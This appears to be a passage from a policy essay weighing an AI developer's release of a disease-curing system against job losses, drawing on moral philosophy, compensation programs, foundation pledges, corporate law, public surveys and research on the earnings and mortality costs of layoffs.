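A doctor who gives her only dose of medicine to one patient did not make the others ill. Most decisions in a health service are like this, as are most of the cases philosophers use to test limited aggregation. In the reference case, however, the developer would cause 100,000 workers to lose pay they would otherwise have kept if it released its system. The 2,000 patients who would die if it withheld the system have a disease it had no part in causing. Some critics think that adding up gains and losses ignores this difference. Others doubt that an AI company has any right to act on the result, even if it does the sum correctly.

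### Harming and failing to help

The philosopher Philippa Foot illustrated the difference between harming people and failing to help them with two versions of a rescue. In the first, a driver rushing to save five people from a rising tide cannot stop to save one person drowning elsewhere. In the second, she can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. In both cases, saving the five means that one person dies, but most people think she may leave the drowning person and may not run over the trapped one. On this view, people's claim not to be harmed is stronger than their claim to be helped, so a good result does not automatically excuse the harm that produced it.

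James Rachels argued in 1975 that the distinction between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally in itself. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones enters the bathroom with the same plan, finds that his cousin has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Jones did nothing, but he seems as bad as Smith. Rachels concluded that killing usually seems worse than letting die only because killers tend to have worse motives. That doesn't explain Foot's two cases, because the driver has the same good motive in both.

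Someone who accepts the distinction can still allow some harms by giving the losses a developer causes more weight than the gains it fails to provide. If lives are counted at their full official value, the release passes the cost-benefit test as long as each dollar workers lose counts as less than about $2.37 ($28.4 billion ÷ $12 billion). If those losses count three times as much as the gains, the developer should withhold the system. At the exchange rates charities use, the release fails even with no extra weight on the losses.

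The distinction between harming and failing to help also fits the reference case less well than it fits Foot's driver. Employers make the final decision to cut jobs, so the developer is partly a supplier of tools that other people use, but that is a weak excuse for a company that advertises its software as a replacement for staff. A developer that has not built a cure is only failing to help patients. If it has built one and uses its patent to stop anyone else from making it, it is keeping patients from a treatment, which is closer to harming them. Withdrawing a system that hospitals already relied on would be even closer to harm.

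### Losing to a better competitor

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument that displaced workers are not wronged. In *On Liberty* (1859), he pointed out that whoever wins a post in a crowded profession gains from the other candidates' loss. Society gives the losers no right to be spared this, because people in general do better when everyone can pursue their aims without worrying about rivals' disappointment. Mill excepted those who won by "fraud or treachery, and force." On this account, a bookkeeper who loses her clients to cheaper software is like one who loses them to a better bookkeeper. Her loss is real, but nobody has taken anything that belonged to her, since her clients were always free to leave.

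Mill's argument rests on the general interest, and it works best when people who lose one competition can enter others. Typists replaced by a transcription program can still compete for other office jobs. OpenAI's Charter, however, describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Someone who lost her job to such a system would have to compete with it in almost every other occupation. She could still benefit from cheaper goods or a government payment, but Mill's argument would then depend on those benefits reaching her. The argument applies fairly well to the workers in the reference case, who find new jobs at 20% less pay, but much less well to Amodei's scenario, in which a fifth of people have no job.

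There is also a dispute about whether the competition is fair. In a review of *The Means of Prediction* (2025), by the economist Maximilian Kasy, Autor (2026) discusses the objection that people can refuse to buy AI, just as they can refuse to buy breakfast cereal. Kasy responds by comparing AI to the enclosure movement in England, which turned common land into private property. Farming became more productive, but many small farmers ended up poorer. AI companies have similarly built products from writing, pictures and code that people put online without expecting payment. Autor considers the reply that this material is still where its creators left it, and finds it practically meaningless if the resulting systems displace the illustrators, translators and reporters who made it.

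This comparison does not show that AI companies used fraud or force in Mill's sense. Enclosure also took land from the people who farmed it, whereas a translator can still translate after a company has trained a model on her work. She loses customers, whom Mill thought she had no right to keep. Her complaint has to be that the company used her own labor to win them without paying her. That gives her a stronger claim than a warehouse worker replaced by a robot, though both may lose the same pay.

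Mill defended competition, but he also thought the public could have a duty to workers who lose their jobs without being wronged. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he wrote that when machinery puts laborers out of work, legislators should look after those "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity." He added that if investment in machinery ever grew fast enough to seriously reduce the funds that support workers, lawmakers ought to slow it down. These are duties of legislators, so they give a developer little guidance on what it owes displaced workers itself.

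### When compensation is only possible

The economist Amartya Sen objected that the Kaldor-Hicks test, which a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers, is either unnecessary or unconvincing. If the winners do pay, nobody ends up worse off, so a much less controversial principle already justifies the change. If they don't, their ability to pay is no comfort to the losers and doesn't justify the loss.

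Someone can also be justified in causing a harm and still owe compensation for it. In 1905 the crew of a steamship kept it tied to a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, during a violent storm, and the waves damaged the dock by throwing the ship against it. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the state's supreme court ruled that the crew had acted reasonably, since casting off would have put the ship in danger. It still made the shipowner pay the dock's owner $500, because the shipowner had saved its property at the dock owner's expense.

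If the same reasoning holds for AI, a developer could be right to release the cure and still owe something to the workers. Weighing costs against benefits would determine whether to release it, and a separate principle would determine what the workers are owed. The analogy is imperfect because the shipowner damaged property, and the workers did not own their jobs. It is also less clear who should pay. In Duluth, the party that caused the damage also gained from it. In the reference case, the patients gain their lives, employers save on wages, customers may pay lower prices, and the developer receives only part of the money. A tax on all the winners would match the burden to the gain better than charging the developer alone, but only a government can levy one.

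Even full replacement of lost pay would leave the workers' other losses, such as status and daily structure, which money repairs poorly.

### What real schemes have achieved

The United States has the longest record of compensating people harmed by an economic change that benefits the country as a whole. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers who lose their jobs to imports. The Department of Labor investigates each layoff, and if it finds that trade was a cause, the workers can get paid training, extended unemployment benefits while they train, and help looking for work or moving. Congress let the program's authority to approve new groups of workers lapse in July 2022.

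Trade Adjustment Assistance reached only a fraction of the people hurt by trade. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied areas that faced more competition from China between 1990 and 2007. For every $1,000 per worker of extra exposure to Chinese imports, annual government payments of all kinds rose by about $58 per person. Less than $1 of that came from Trade Adjustment Assistance. Most of the rise came from programs unrelated to trade, including disability benefits and public medical insurance.

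Evaluations disagree about how the program affected participants. Peter Schochet and colleagues compared participants with unemployment benefit claimants who lived in the same areas and had similar work histories. In the last of the four years studied, participants earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group. Including the earnings participants gave up while training, the program's cost to society exceeded its benefits by about $54,000 per participant. The design's weakness is that participants may have come from industries in steeper decline, in ways the records do not show.

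Benjamin Hyman got around that problem by comparing workers whose petitions went to lenient government investigators with workers whose petitions went to strict ones. The choice of investigator is close to random, so he could estimate the effect of approval on otherwise similar people. His data covered about 300,000 displaced workers. Those who won approval earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years, although they gave up roughly $10,000 in income while they trained. Their yearly advantage disappeared by the end of that period.

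This stronger design suggests that the program helped workers considerably but did not fully make up their losses. In the reference case, an extra $50,000 would cover about 42% of a worker's $120,000 loss. The result may not carry over to AI, because retraining works by moving people from shrinking occupations into others. If AI systems are improving at office work in general, someone who retrains as a medical coder or a junior programmer could lose the new job too.

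Wage insurance pays a displaced worker part of the difference between the old wage and a lower new one, so no one has to guess which jobs will last. Trade Adjustment Assistance included a version for people aged 50 or over who found work paying no more than $50,000 a year. They received half the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by roughly 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years and increased total earnings over four years by about $18,000. Because workers found jobs sooner, they paid more tax and drew less in benefits, and the researchers calculated that the scheme paid for itself.

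An earlier experiment in Canada had more modest results. Researchers randomly offered some displaced workers a supplement worth 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The offer raised full-time employment by only about four percentage points. Random assignment provides better evidence than an age cutoff, though the Canadian workers had to meet a deadline and were of all ages.

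Wage insurance on American terms would do little for the workers in the reference case. A worker whose pay falls from $60,000 to $48,000 would reach the $10,000 limit before the end of the second year, having recovered about 8% of the ten-year loss, and anyone under 50 would get nothing. Paying half the difference for all ten years would cost $6 billion. A large company or a government could afford that, but wage insurance helps only people who find another job, and that limit matters more for AI.

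### What developers have promised

AI companies and their founders have promised sums that are large by the standards of philanthropy. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the OpenAI Foundation's tax filing. The foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than the assets of Harvard University or the Gates Foundation. It gave away about $41 million that year. It has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their assets a year, but the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so the rule does not apply to it. If it did, the foundation would have to distribute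 more than $8 billion a year.

The best-known promise is the $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience. The foundation has set no date for spending all of it, and the grants announced so far are much smaller:

| Announced in 2026 | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April | More than $100 million | Alzheimer's research at six institutions |
| May | $250 million | Economic transition |
| May | More than $130 million | AI resilience |
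| September | More than $125 million | Public datasets for medical research |
| October | $50 million | 163 community nonprofits in the US |

The medical money goes to early research. Trefethen's *AI for Alzheimer's* lists five kinds of work, from mapping the causes of the disease to testing cheap off-patent drugs, which companies have little reason to study. Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026) describes a project to publish the records of failed drug programs so that other teams can learn from them. None of this is a cure yet, and Trefethen expects some of the experiments to fail.

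The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the closest thing to help for displaced workers. Siddarth and Zaremba, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, divide it among measuring AI's economic effects, supporting workers through disruption, and designing ways to share gains if income shifts from wages to the owners of capital. They mention wage insurance and easier access to unemployment benefits, and acknowledge that the evidence on traditional retraining is mixed. The money will pay for research, pilots and partnerships. If the foundation instead divided all of it among the 100,000 workers in the reference case, each would receive $2,500, about 2% of the loss. Siddarth and Zaremba expected to announce the first projects later in 2026, but none of the ten newest headlines on the foundation's news page in early November announced any awards.

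The October grants support arts groups, local news organizations, and charities that help with housing or disability benefits. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) explains that recipients may use any AI tool or none. An advisory commission that included the labor leader Dolores Huerta recommended the grant program. Fortune (2026) reported that the commission also urged OpenAI to put far more money into its nonprofit and to consult communities widely about how AI affects them.

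These budgets do not support an exchange rate between health and income. The $25 billion is 100 times the $250 million for economic transition, but it also covers AI resilience, which Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, divides into biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and their effects on young people. The two medical grant programs announced so far total about $225 million, slightly less than the sum for economic transition, which would suggest that the foundation values health and jobs about equally. Budgets also depend on which projects are ready, which staff are in place, and what other funders already pay for. A foundation could care about workers more than anything else and still spend little on them if it thought that only governments could replace their incomes.

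Like OpenAI's grants, the Anthropic founders' pledge of 80% of their equity is voluntary, and no displaced worker can demand a share of it. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes a more binding commitment, in which an AI company would sign a contract promising to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large compared with the world economy. Companies might accept terms early that they would resist later, because the expected cost of signing is low while such profits are unlikely.

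One illustrative schedule in the proposal works like income tax brackets. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output is $120 trillion, a company that earns $200 billion owes 1% of the $80 billion above the first threshold, or $800 million. A company that earns $1.2 trillion owes $10.8 billion, which is still less than the $12 billion that workers lose in the reference case. The obligation depends on profit rather than harm. If competition among developers kept prices low, employers and their customers would keep most of the savings from automation, and the clause might never apply, however many people lost their jobs.

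### Who has the standing to choose

If a developer compensated every displaced worker in full, people could still ask why it should decide. Health insurers have faced the same question for decades. Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed an answer in 1997, when private insurers in the United States were deciding which treatments to pay for and many patients thought the insurers had no right to. Their approach, called accountability for reasonableness, starts from the observation that fair-minded people disagree about principles, such as how much priority to give the sickest patients. People who disagree about the right answer may still agree on a fair way to reach one.

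The approach distinguishes a right decision from a legitimate one. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares a legitimate decision to an acquittal in a fair trial, which people can accept as properly made even if they believe the defendant is guilty.

To count as legitimate in this sense, a decision has to meet four conditions, which *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* sets out for hospitals:

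1. **Relevance.** The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people can agree are relevant in that setting.
2. **Publicity.** Anyone can find out what the decision was and why.
3. **Appeals.** People can challenge the decision, and new evidence or arguments can change it.
4. **Enforcement.** Voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

An AI developer could already publish its estimates of jobs lost and lives saved, and say how much importance it gave to each. Appeals are harder to arrange, because a displaced bookkeeper is often not a customer of the developer and may not know which company's system her employer bought. Some decisions are also hard to reverse, since a company can switch off a model that it runs itself but cannot recall one whose weights it has published. Enforcement is the weakest point, because a company that regulates its own process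 can drop it when it becomes expensive.

The relevance condition has drawn the most pointed criticism. *Legitimate allocation of public healthcare* argues that institutions generally can't use it to tell relevant reasons from irrelevant ones. For example, fair-minded people disagree about whether a $120 loss is relevant when lives are at stake, so a rule that admits only reasons they can all accept doesn't settle what to do. A developer might also argue that it must release early to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and patients and workers could reasonably disagree about whether that is a relevant reason or a commercial one. The conditions would therefore force a developer to explain itself, which is valuable, but would often leave the choice open.

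### The case for democratic control

In *The Political Economy of AI*, Kasy (2024) thinks explanations from companies are not enough. He starts from the premise that an AI system pursues a measurable objective that somebody chose. Since people's interests conflict, almost any objective creates winners and losers, and judging the result means deciding how much each person's gain or loss counts. Companies choose objectives that serve their profits. In his view, they are "structurally incapable" of choosing technology for the general good, however ethical their engineers are, unless strikes, boycotts, lawsuits or regulation make it profitable. He adds that people have an interest in governing themselves, even if a company would have made the same choice for them.

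Kasy wants the people whom a system affects to control its objectives, data and computing power, in workplaces and schools as well as in parliaments. In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), a research center on inequality, he proposed laws requiring anyone who runs an automated decision system to disclose its objective. Randomly chosen citizens' councils could then debate the objective and perhaps make binding changes. His model is Ireland, where 100 people met for a year and recommended liberal reforms on divisive issues such as abortion and marriage equality. In his review, Autor notes that Kasy doesn't fully address whether his argument is specific to AI or applies to concentrated corporate power in general.

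Disclosure suits Kasy's examples, such as a social network that maximizes clicks on advertisements, better than it suits the release of a general-purpose model. Knowing how a developer trained a model does little to help predict which jobs its customers will cut. A citizens' council could still debate whether and when to release it, but somebody has to decide who sits on the council. If only Americans take part, patients in other countries have no say. Voting also ignores how much each person has at stake. In the spread version, 100 million households could outvote 2,000 patients to save $120 each, though they might well vote the other way if they didn't yet know who would fall ill.

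Democratic governments don't reliably look after displaced workers either. Congress gave very little to those displaced by the clean air rules, and it let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse. A developer could cite this record as a reason to do more for workers itself, but it is a poor reason to think the developer has more right to decide, because voters can replace a Congress that neglects them but not a company's board.

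### What the law requires of directors

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in its 2025 restructuring, so its directors, like Anthropic's, must balance profit with the public benefit and the interests of people such as displaced workers and patients. The Delaware statute does not specify how to weigh these interests or require directors to calculate the balance. Directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. In the reference case, reasonable methods can support either releasing or withholding, so either choice would almost certainly be lawful. A public benefit corporation must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects, but it need not publish the report.

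Workers and patients cannot sue over how directors balance profit against other interests. Under the statute, directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in that balance, and only stockholders can sue to enforce it. Those stockholders must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company such as Anthropic, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The law therefore protects directors who choose to give up profit for the sake of workers or patients, but it gives workers and patients no way to make them do it.

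### What Americans told Anthropic

Public opinion is another possible source of authority. Anthropic (2026) published the first results of its Public Record survey, for which the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 people online between November 1 and December 11, 2025. Respondents were aged 16 or over and lived in the 50 US states, the District of Columbia or Puerto Rico. Weights made the sample match the population by state, age, gender, education and race. The national margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, but estimates for small states are much less precise because their samples were small. Alaska's had only 232 people.

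| Question | Main answers |
|---|---|
| Top three hopes for AI, from a list of 17 | Curing diseases 48%; helping people with disabilities 36%; technological progress 23%; making life easier 23% |
| Worries, from a list of 20 harms | Job loss 64%; people becoming unable to think for themselves 56%; misinformation 52% |
| What would best make AI benefit humanity (top three) | Legal liability for AI companies 47%; safety before growth 44%; independent watchdogs 29%; slowing development 27% |
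| Whom they trust to make decisions about AI | Independent experts 43%; federal government 20%; international bodies 20%; state and local government 19%; AI companies 15% |

Job loss was the most common worry in every state, from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa, and among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%). The share who worried was nearly 10 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less. People who used AI at work every day were less likely to worry (54%) than those who did not use it at all (70%). Anthropic suggests that experience may teach people to work with AI or show them its limits, but people who already felt secure may also have adopted it sooner.

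Respondents also rated AI on 14 kinds of work. Three quarters thought it was at least as good as people at research, but for most of the tasks, a majority did not want it involved in their own jobs. About 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, with the strongest support for action on privacy (56%), child safety (52%) and liability for harm (49%). The 6% who used AI daily both at work and at home trusted AI companies more than other respondents did, but were just as likely to want the government involved (74%).

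The survey cannot show how people would trade cures against jobs, because respondents were not asked to choose between them. Although 64% worried about job loss and 48% put curing disease among their top hopes, this doesn't show that Americans fear job loss more than they want cures. People could name only three hopes but as many worries as they liked, and Anthropic warns that the two sets of figures are not comparable. Since the two percentages add up to 112, at least 12% of the sample gave both answers. To learn what those people would give up, researchers would have to ask them to choose, as IDinsight did with people on low incomes in Kenya and Ghana. Even then, the answers would come only from Americans.

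Only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about AI, according to a survey published by Anthropic, which had no incentive to report a low figure. But trust in the federal government is only five points higher, and fewer than half of Americans trust even independent experts. The survey is good evidence that developers lack the public's confidence, but it does little to show who should decide instead.

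### Deciding by default

Developers can reply that they cannot avoid the choice, because a company must set some price and some release date. If it waits for a legislature to decide, workers will keep their pay for longer, but patients who cannot wait will die. Releasing at once would save those patients, and workers would lose their pay sooner.

Kasy notes that analysts can work backward from a society's actual policies to the weights that would justify them, and he interprets those weights as a measure of whose interests have power. The same method works for a release, though not for charitable budgets, because a single decision produces both the gain and the loss. In the spread version, releasing is justified only if a healthy year is worth at least 6.7 log units, so a developer that releases acts as if it were worth at least that much, and one that withholds acts as if it were worth less.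 This shows what value would justify the decision, but not what the developer believed, since the developer may have been thinking only about revenue.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because having to decide does not give a developer the authority to decide however it likes. Someone who finds a wallet in the street has to do something with it, but may not spend the money. What the finder may do depends on the owner's interests, and the obvious step is to return the wallet. The nearest equivalent for a developer is to prefer options that leave other people a real choice. It could release its AI in stages, starting with medical research, and publish its forecasts early enough for a government to respond. Before the first layoffs, it could also sign a contract to fund wage insurance.

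Companies have begun to use the language of democratic choice. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the intelligence age* offers economic policy ideas for others to challenge or "choose among through the democratic process," and invites comments by email. Siddarth and Zaremba want workers to have a say over how employers deploy AI. Kasy would class most of this as consultation, which a company can overrule whenever it becomes inconvenient. A council or regulator that could actually delay a release would give the public more control, but each month of delay would also make patients wait longer for any health benefits, and most of them would have had little say in the decision either.

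## What losing a job costs, and whether AI is causing it

Anyone deciding on a release needs to know how much displaced workers lose, because the methods disagree most when losses are deep and fall on few people. The reference case assumes a loss of 20% of pay for ten years. Economists can check that assumption because they have tracked laid-off workers through official records for decades. They know much less about how many of today's job losses AI has caused.

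### Lost earnings

In 1993 Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan published a study of Pennsylvania, which had a severe recession in the early 1980s. They compared long-serving workers who left shrinking firms with similar workers who did not. The displaced workers' earnings fell by more than half at first, and five years later the gap was still 30% of their old pay.

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, made a similar comparison for the whole country, using Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They looked at men aged 50 or under who had worked for the same employer for at least three years and left while it was cutting at least 30% of its staff. To estimate what each man would otherwise have earned, they used the pay of similar men who stayed in their jobs. They added up the shortfall over 20 years and discounted it at 5% a year. The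 average loss was 1.7 years of previous pay, but it depended heavily on the job market at the time:

| Unemployment rate when the man lost his job | Present value of the loss, in years of previous pay |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 |
| 5 to 5.9% | 1.56 |
| 6 to 6.9% | 1.58 |
| 7 to 7.9% | 2.07 |
| 8% or more | 2.82 |

By the same calculation, losing 20% of pay for ten years costs 1.6 years' pay, so the reference case resembles a mass layoff in fairly good times. The 100,000 workers would lose about $9.7 billion in present value, or about $16.9 billion (74% more) if the layoffs came when unemployment was 8% or higher. The welfare weights used earlier raised the cost of the same pay cut by at most a quarter, so the timing of a release can matter more than the choice of weight.

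The losses last a long time. Men who lost their jobs in recessions earned 39% less than expected in the first year and were still 15 to 20% behind after 10 to 20 years. In expansions, the gap was 25% at first and about 10% in the long run. Most people who lose a job find another, so most of the loss comes from lower wages or shorter hours in later jobs.

Women lost 1.5 years' pay on average. Men in their twenties and men in their thirties lost about the same number of dollars, but that was 2.1 years' pay for the younger men and 1.2 for the older ones, because the younger men had been earning less. The estimated losses shrink by about a quarter if the comparison group includes people who left their employers for other reasons, though Davis and von Wachter think the larger figures are closer to the truth.

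Losing a job in a small layoff may do less damage than losing one in a mass layoff. Swedish employers use a last-in, first-out rule for layoffs, so two people with nearly the same length of service can face very different risks of losing their jobs. *Reconsidering the Cost of Job Loss* (Cederlöf, 2025) compares such people and finds permanent earnings losses only after mass layoffs. Workers who lost their jobs in smaller layoffs recovered fully. It isn't obvious which pattern layoffs caused by AI would follow. A firm that uses AI to replace three bookkeepers makes a small layoff, but if every firm in the city does the same that year, the bookkeepers will compete for the few jobs left, much as they would after a factory closure.

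A government survey suggests that job losses, and pay cuts after them, have recently become more common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that 7.4 million Americans were displaced from their jobs from 2023 through 2025, up from 6.3 million in the previous survey, which covered 2021 through 2023. Among long-serving workers who went from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62%. By January 2026, 73% of the long-serving workers aged 25 to 54 were working again, compared with 57% of those aged 55 to 64. The survey compares new pay with old pay, so it leaves out the raises people would have received had they kept their jobs.

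### Lost health

If only health counts, the concentrated version does more harm than good when the average worker loses more than 0.3 QALY. The best-known estimate of how job loss affects length of life is well above that. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, linked the Pennsylvania earnings records to death records up to 2006. In the year after losing a stable job, men were 50 to 100% more likely to die than similar men who had not been displaced. The difference shrank over time but was still 10 to 15% after 20 years. If it lasted for the rest of their lives, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life. At $5 million per statistical life, Sullivan and von Wachter valued a loss of 1.5 years at about $100,000, on top of about $200,000 in lost earnings.

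Pennsylvania was probably close to a worst case, because the recession there was unusually deep and the men lost unusually large amounts of pay. Men who lost their jobs near retirement, and could soon get pensions and public health insurance, showed little effect.

It is also hard to tell whether losing a job makes people ill or illness costs them their jobs, so researchers often study complete closures, as they did for life satisfaction. But failing firms may have had less healthy staff all along. Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink (2015) tested this in *Job Loss, Firm-Level Heterogeneity and Mortality*, using Dutch records on men aged 45 to 59 whose employers suddenly closed. Losing the job at first appeared to raise a man's chance of dying within five years by 0.83 percentage points. Adjusting for the earlier death rates and other characteristics of each firm's workforce reduced the estimate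 to 0.60 points, still a 34% increase.

Two Nordic studies, like the Pennsylvania one, found that the risk of death rises most soon after a job loss and that the increase then shrinks. Browning and Heinesen (2011), in *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, followed about 33,000 Danish men whose workplaces closed. Their risk of death was 84% higher in the first year, 17% higher over ten years and 10% higher over 20. The extra deaths were from causes such as circulatory disease, suicide and alcohol, and the effect was larger where local unemployment was high. In Finland, Zellers, Azzi and colleagues (2024), in *Causally-informative analyses of the effect of job displacement*, tracked 590,823 men and women through the crash of the early 1990s and up to 2020. Those who lost their jobs had a 17% higher risk of death over the first decade and a 9% higher risk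 over 30 years.

Some researchers found smaller effects or none. An earlier Danish study detected no rise in hospital treatment for stress-related illness, and an earlier Finnish one found no extra deaths. For older Americans, *The Effect of Job Loss on Health* reports that layoffs could raise yearly death rates by 9.4%, but business closures did no measurable harm. Employers choose whom to lay off, so part of the difference may be that the people they chose were already in poorer health. Losing a job may also hurt more when colleagues keep theirs.

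A recent American estimate is close to the break-even point. Yu, Kezios and colleagues (2025), in *Layoff experience in adulthood and all-cause mortality among US adults, 1979-2022*, counted layoffs among 7,234 people up to 2012 and their deaths over the next ten years. People with one layoff lost an average of 0.27 years of life compared with people who had none, and people with two or more lost 0.39. The margins of error are wide, and poor health may have contributed to some of the layoffs.

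To make these results easier to compare, the table converts them to years of life lost per displaced worker. The conversion assumes that each extra death means 25 years of life lost, and that having a 9% higher risk of death for life means about 0.9 years lost, in proportion to the Pennsylvania estimate.

| Evidence | Years of life lost per displaced worker |
|---|---|
| Sullivan and von Wachter, Pennsylvania men, if the extra risk lasts for life | 1.0 to 1.5 |
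| Zellers and colleagues, Finnish men and women, if the extra risk lasts for life | about 0.9 |
| Yu and colleagues, Americans with one layoff | 0.27 |
| Bloemen and colleagues, Dutch men, deaths within five years only | 0.15 |

The Dutch figure underestimates the lifetime loss because it leaves out deaths after the fifth year. The first two figures may be too high because the extra risk may not last for life. None of them includes nonfatal illness, such as the mental illness that put some of the Danish men in hospital. Including it would probably raise the average loss above 0.3 QALY, but not necessarily above 0.92 QALY, the loss at which the release fails under the inequality aversion from the Dutch survey.

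It is unclear whether replacing lost pay would prevent these deaths. Sullivan and von Wachter calculated that lower long-run earnings could explain 50 to 75% of the lasting increase in mortality, so replacing the pay might protect workers' health. But job loss raised mortality among the Dutch men, partly through strokes and smoking-related cancers, even though unemployment benefits were generous and most of the men received severance pay. Bloemen and colleagues attribute the increase to stress and changes in lifestyle.

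### Families and towns

Losing a job can also harm the worker's family. *In Sickness and in Health* (Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, 2022) uses linked records of Finnish couples to study plant closures during the same crash. For every 10,000 men who lost their jobs, there were 110 extra deaths within 20 years, 40% of them among the men's partners. If each death took 25 years of life, the average loss was about 0.17 years per displaced man and 0.28 years per couple. Partners did little to replace the lost pay. Ten years later, their employment was only 1% higher than that of the partners of men who were not displaced.

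The researchers found no increase in deaths among women who lost their jobs or among their partners. If this holds elsewhere, the harm to health from automation depends partly on whether men or women hold the jobs, and women do most of the customer support work that AI companies expect to automate. But Norwegian researchers found worse heart health in both sexes after job loss, and the American survey showed no clear difference between men and women.

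According to research that Davis and von Wachter review, children do worse at school after a parent loses a job, and a lasting fall in a father's earnings lowers his sons' later earnings. The reference case leaves out these losses because it counts only the worker's pay.

Whole towns can suffer when many people lose their jobs at once. The main American evidence comes from areas whose factories competed with Chinese imports, where Trade Adjustment Assistance reached so few people. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that each $1,000 of extra import exposure per worker lowered yearly wage income by about $549 per working-age adult. Extra government payments of $58 per person replaced only about a tenth of that. Pay also fell outside manufacturing, as former factory workers looked for jobs there and local customers had less to spend. The same economists later found fewer marriages and more children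 in poor single-parent homes in areas where men's factory jobs had disappeared. Employment and income in the most exposed places were still lower in 2019, almost a decade after the surge in imports had levelled off.

Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found higher rates of suicide and related causes of death in counties more exposed to competition from Chinese imports. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* compares areas that lost a car plant between 1999 and 2016 with areas that kept theirs. Five years after a closure, there were about nine more opioid deaths a year per 100,000 working-age adults.

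Comparisons between areas leave out benefits that reach the whole country, such as cheaper goods. They may also overstate the harm in a large city, where a laid-off office worker can apply to many kinds of employer, though a town that depends on one call center is more like a factory town.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

By late 2026 AI had not caused job losses on the scale that Amodei forecast. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November (HRD America). Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about twice the number of workers in the concentrated version, but less than 3% of the 7.4 million people displaced across the economy from 2023 through 2025.

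The true number could be higher or lower. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts that have other causes, since a company with weak sales may prefer to tell investors that it is automating. The reasons companies give can also change quickly. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers cited AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. AI systems did not become less capable between those months, so the monthly figures are a poor measure of how much work AI can take over.

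Some companies may also cut staff to pay for AI that doesn't do those workers' jobs. Andy Challenger, of the same firm, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. The distinction matters for predicting which jobs will be cut next, but the worker loses the same pay either way.

Goldman also estimates that data center construction employs 319,000 more people than it would if it had followed the wider trend in construction since 2022. Subtracting the layoffs to conclude that AI has created 111,000 jobs would be misleading. The layoff figure comes from company announcements, while the construction figure is an estimate that depends on the assumed trend, and many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished. The jobs also go to different people, so an electrician's new job doesn't help a copywriter who has lost hers.

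Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, sees little effect of AI on unemployment so far. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*, describes an analysis McCrory published in July 2026. McCrory compared workers in jobs with many tasks that people use Anthropic's AI model Claude to automate with workers in less exposed jobs, and found that unemployment had not risen more among the exposed workers. He doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year, partly because no occupation in the Labor Department's database consists entirely of tasks that Claude handles, and complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its mistakes.

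McCrory's finding is easier to believe because it contradicts his own chief executive's warnings, although AI companies benefit if the public believes that their products do little harm to workers. Unemployment figures miss some losses because they exclude people who take a worse job or stop looking. Goldman found that industries with higher AI use tend to have weaker job growth and higher unemployment. The link is statistically significant but doesn't show that AI is the cause, since technology firms use AI heavily and had other reasons to cut staff after hiring rapidly during the pandemic.

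### Who has lost so far

The clearest losses are among young people, as McCrory also acknowledges. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford University study payroll records from the company ADP. In August 2026 they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed work. The gap was 13% in the first version of their study, a year earlier. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers, and concluded that the gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people.

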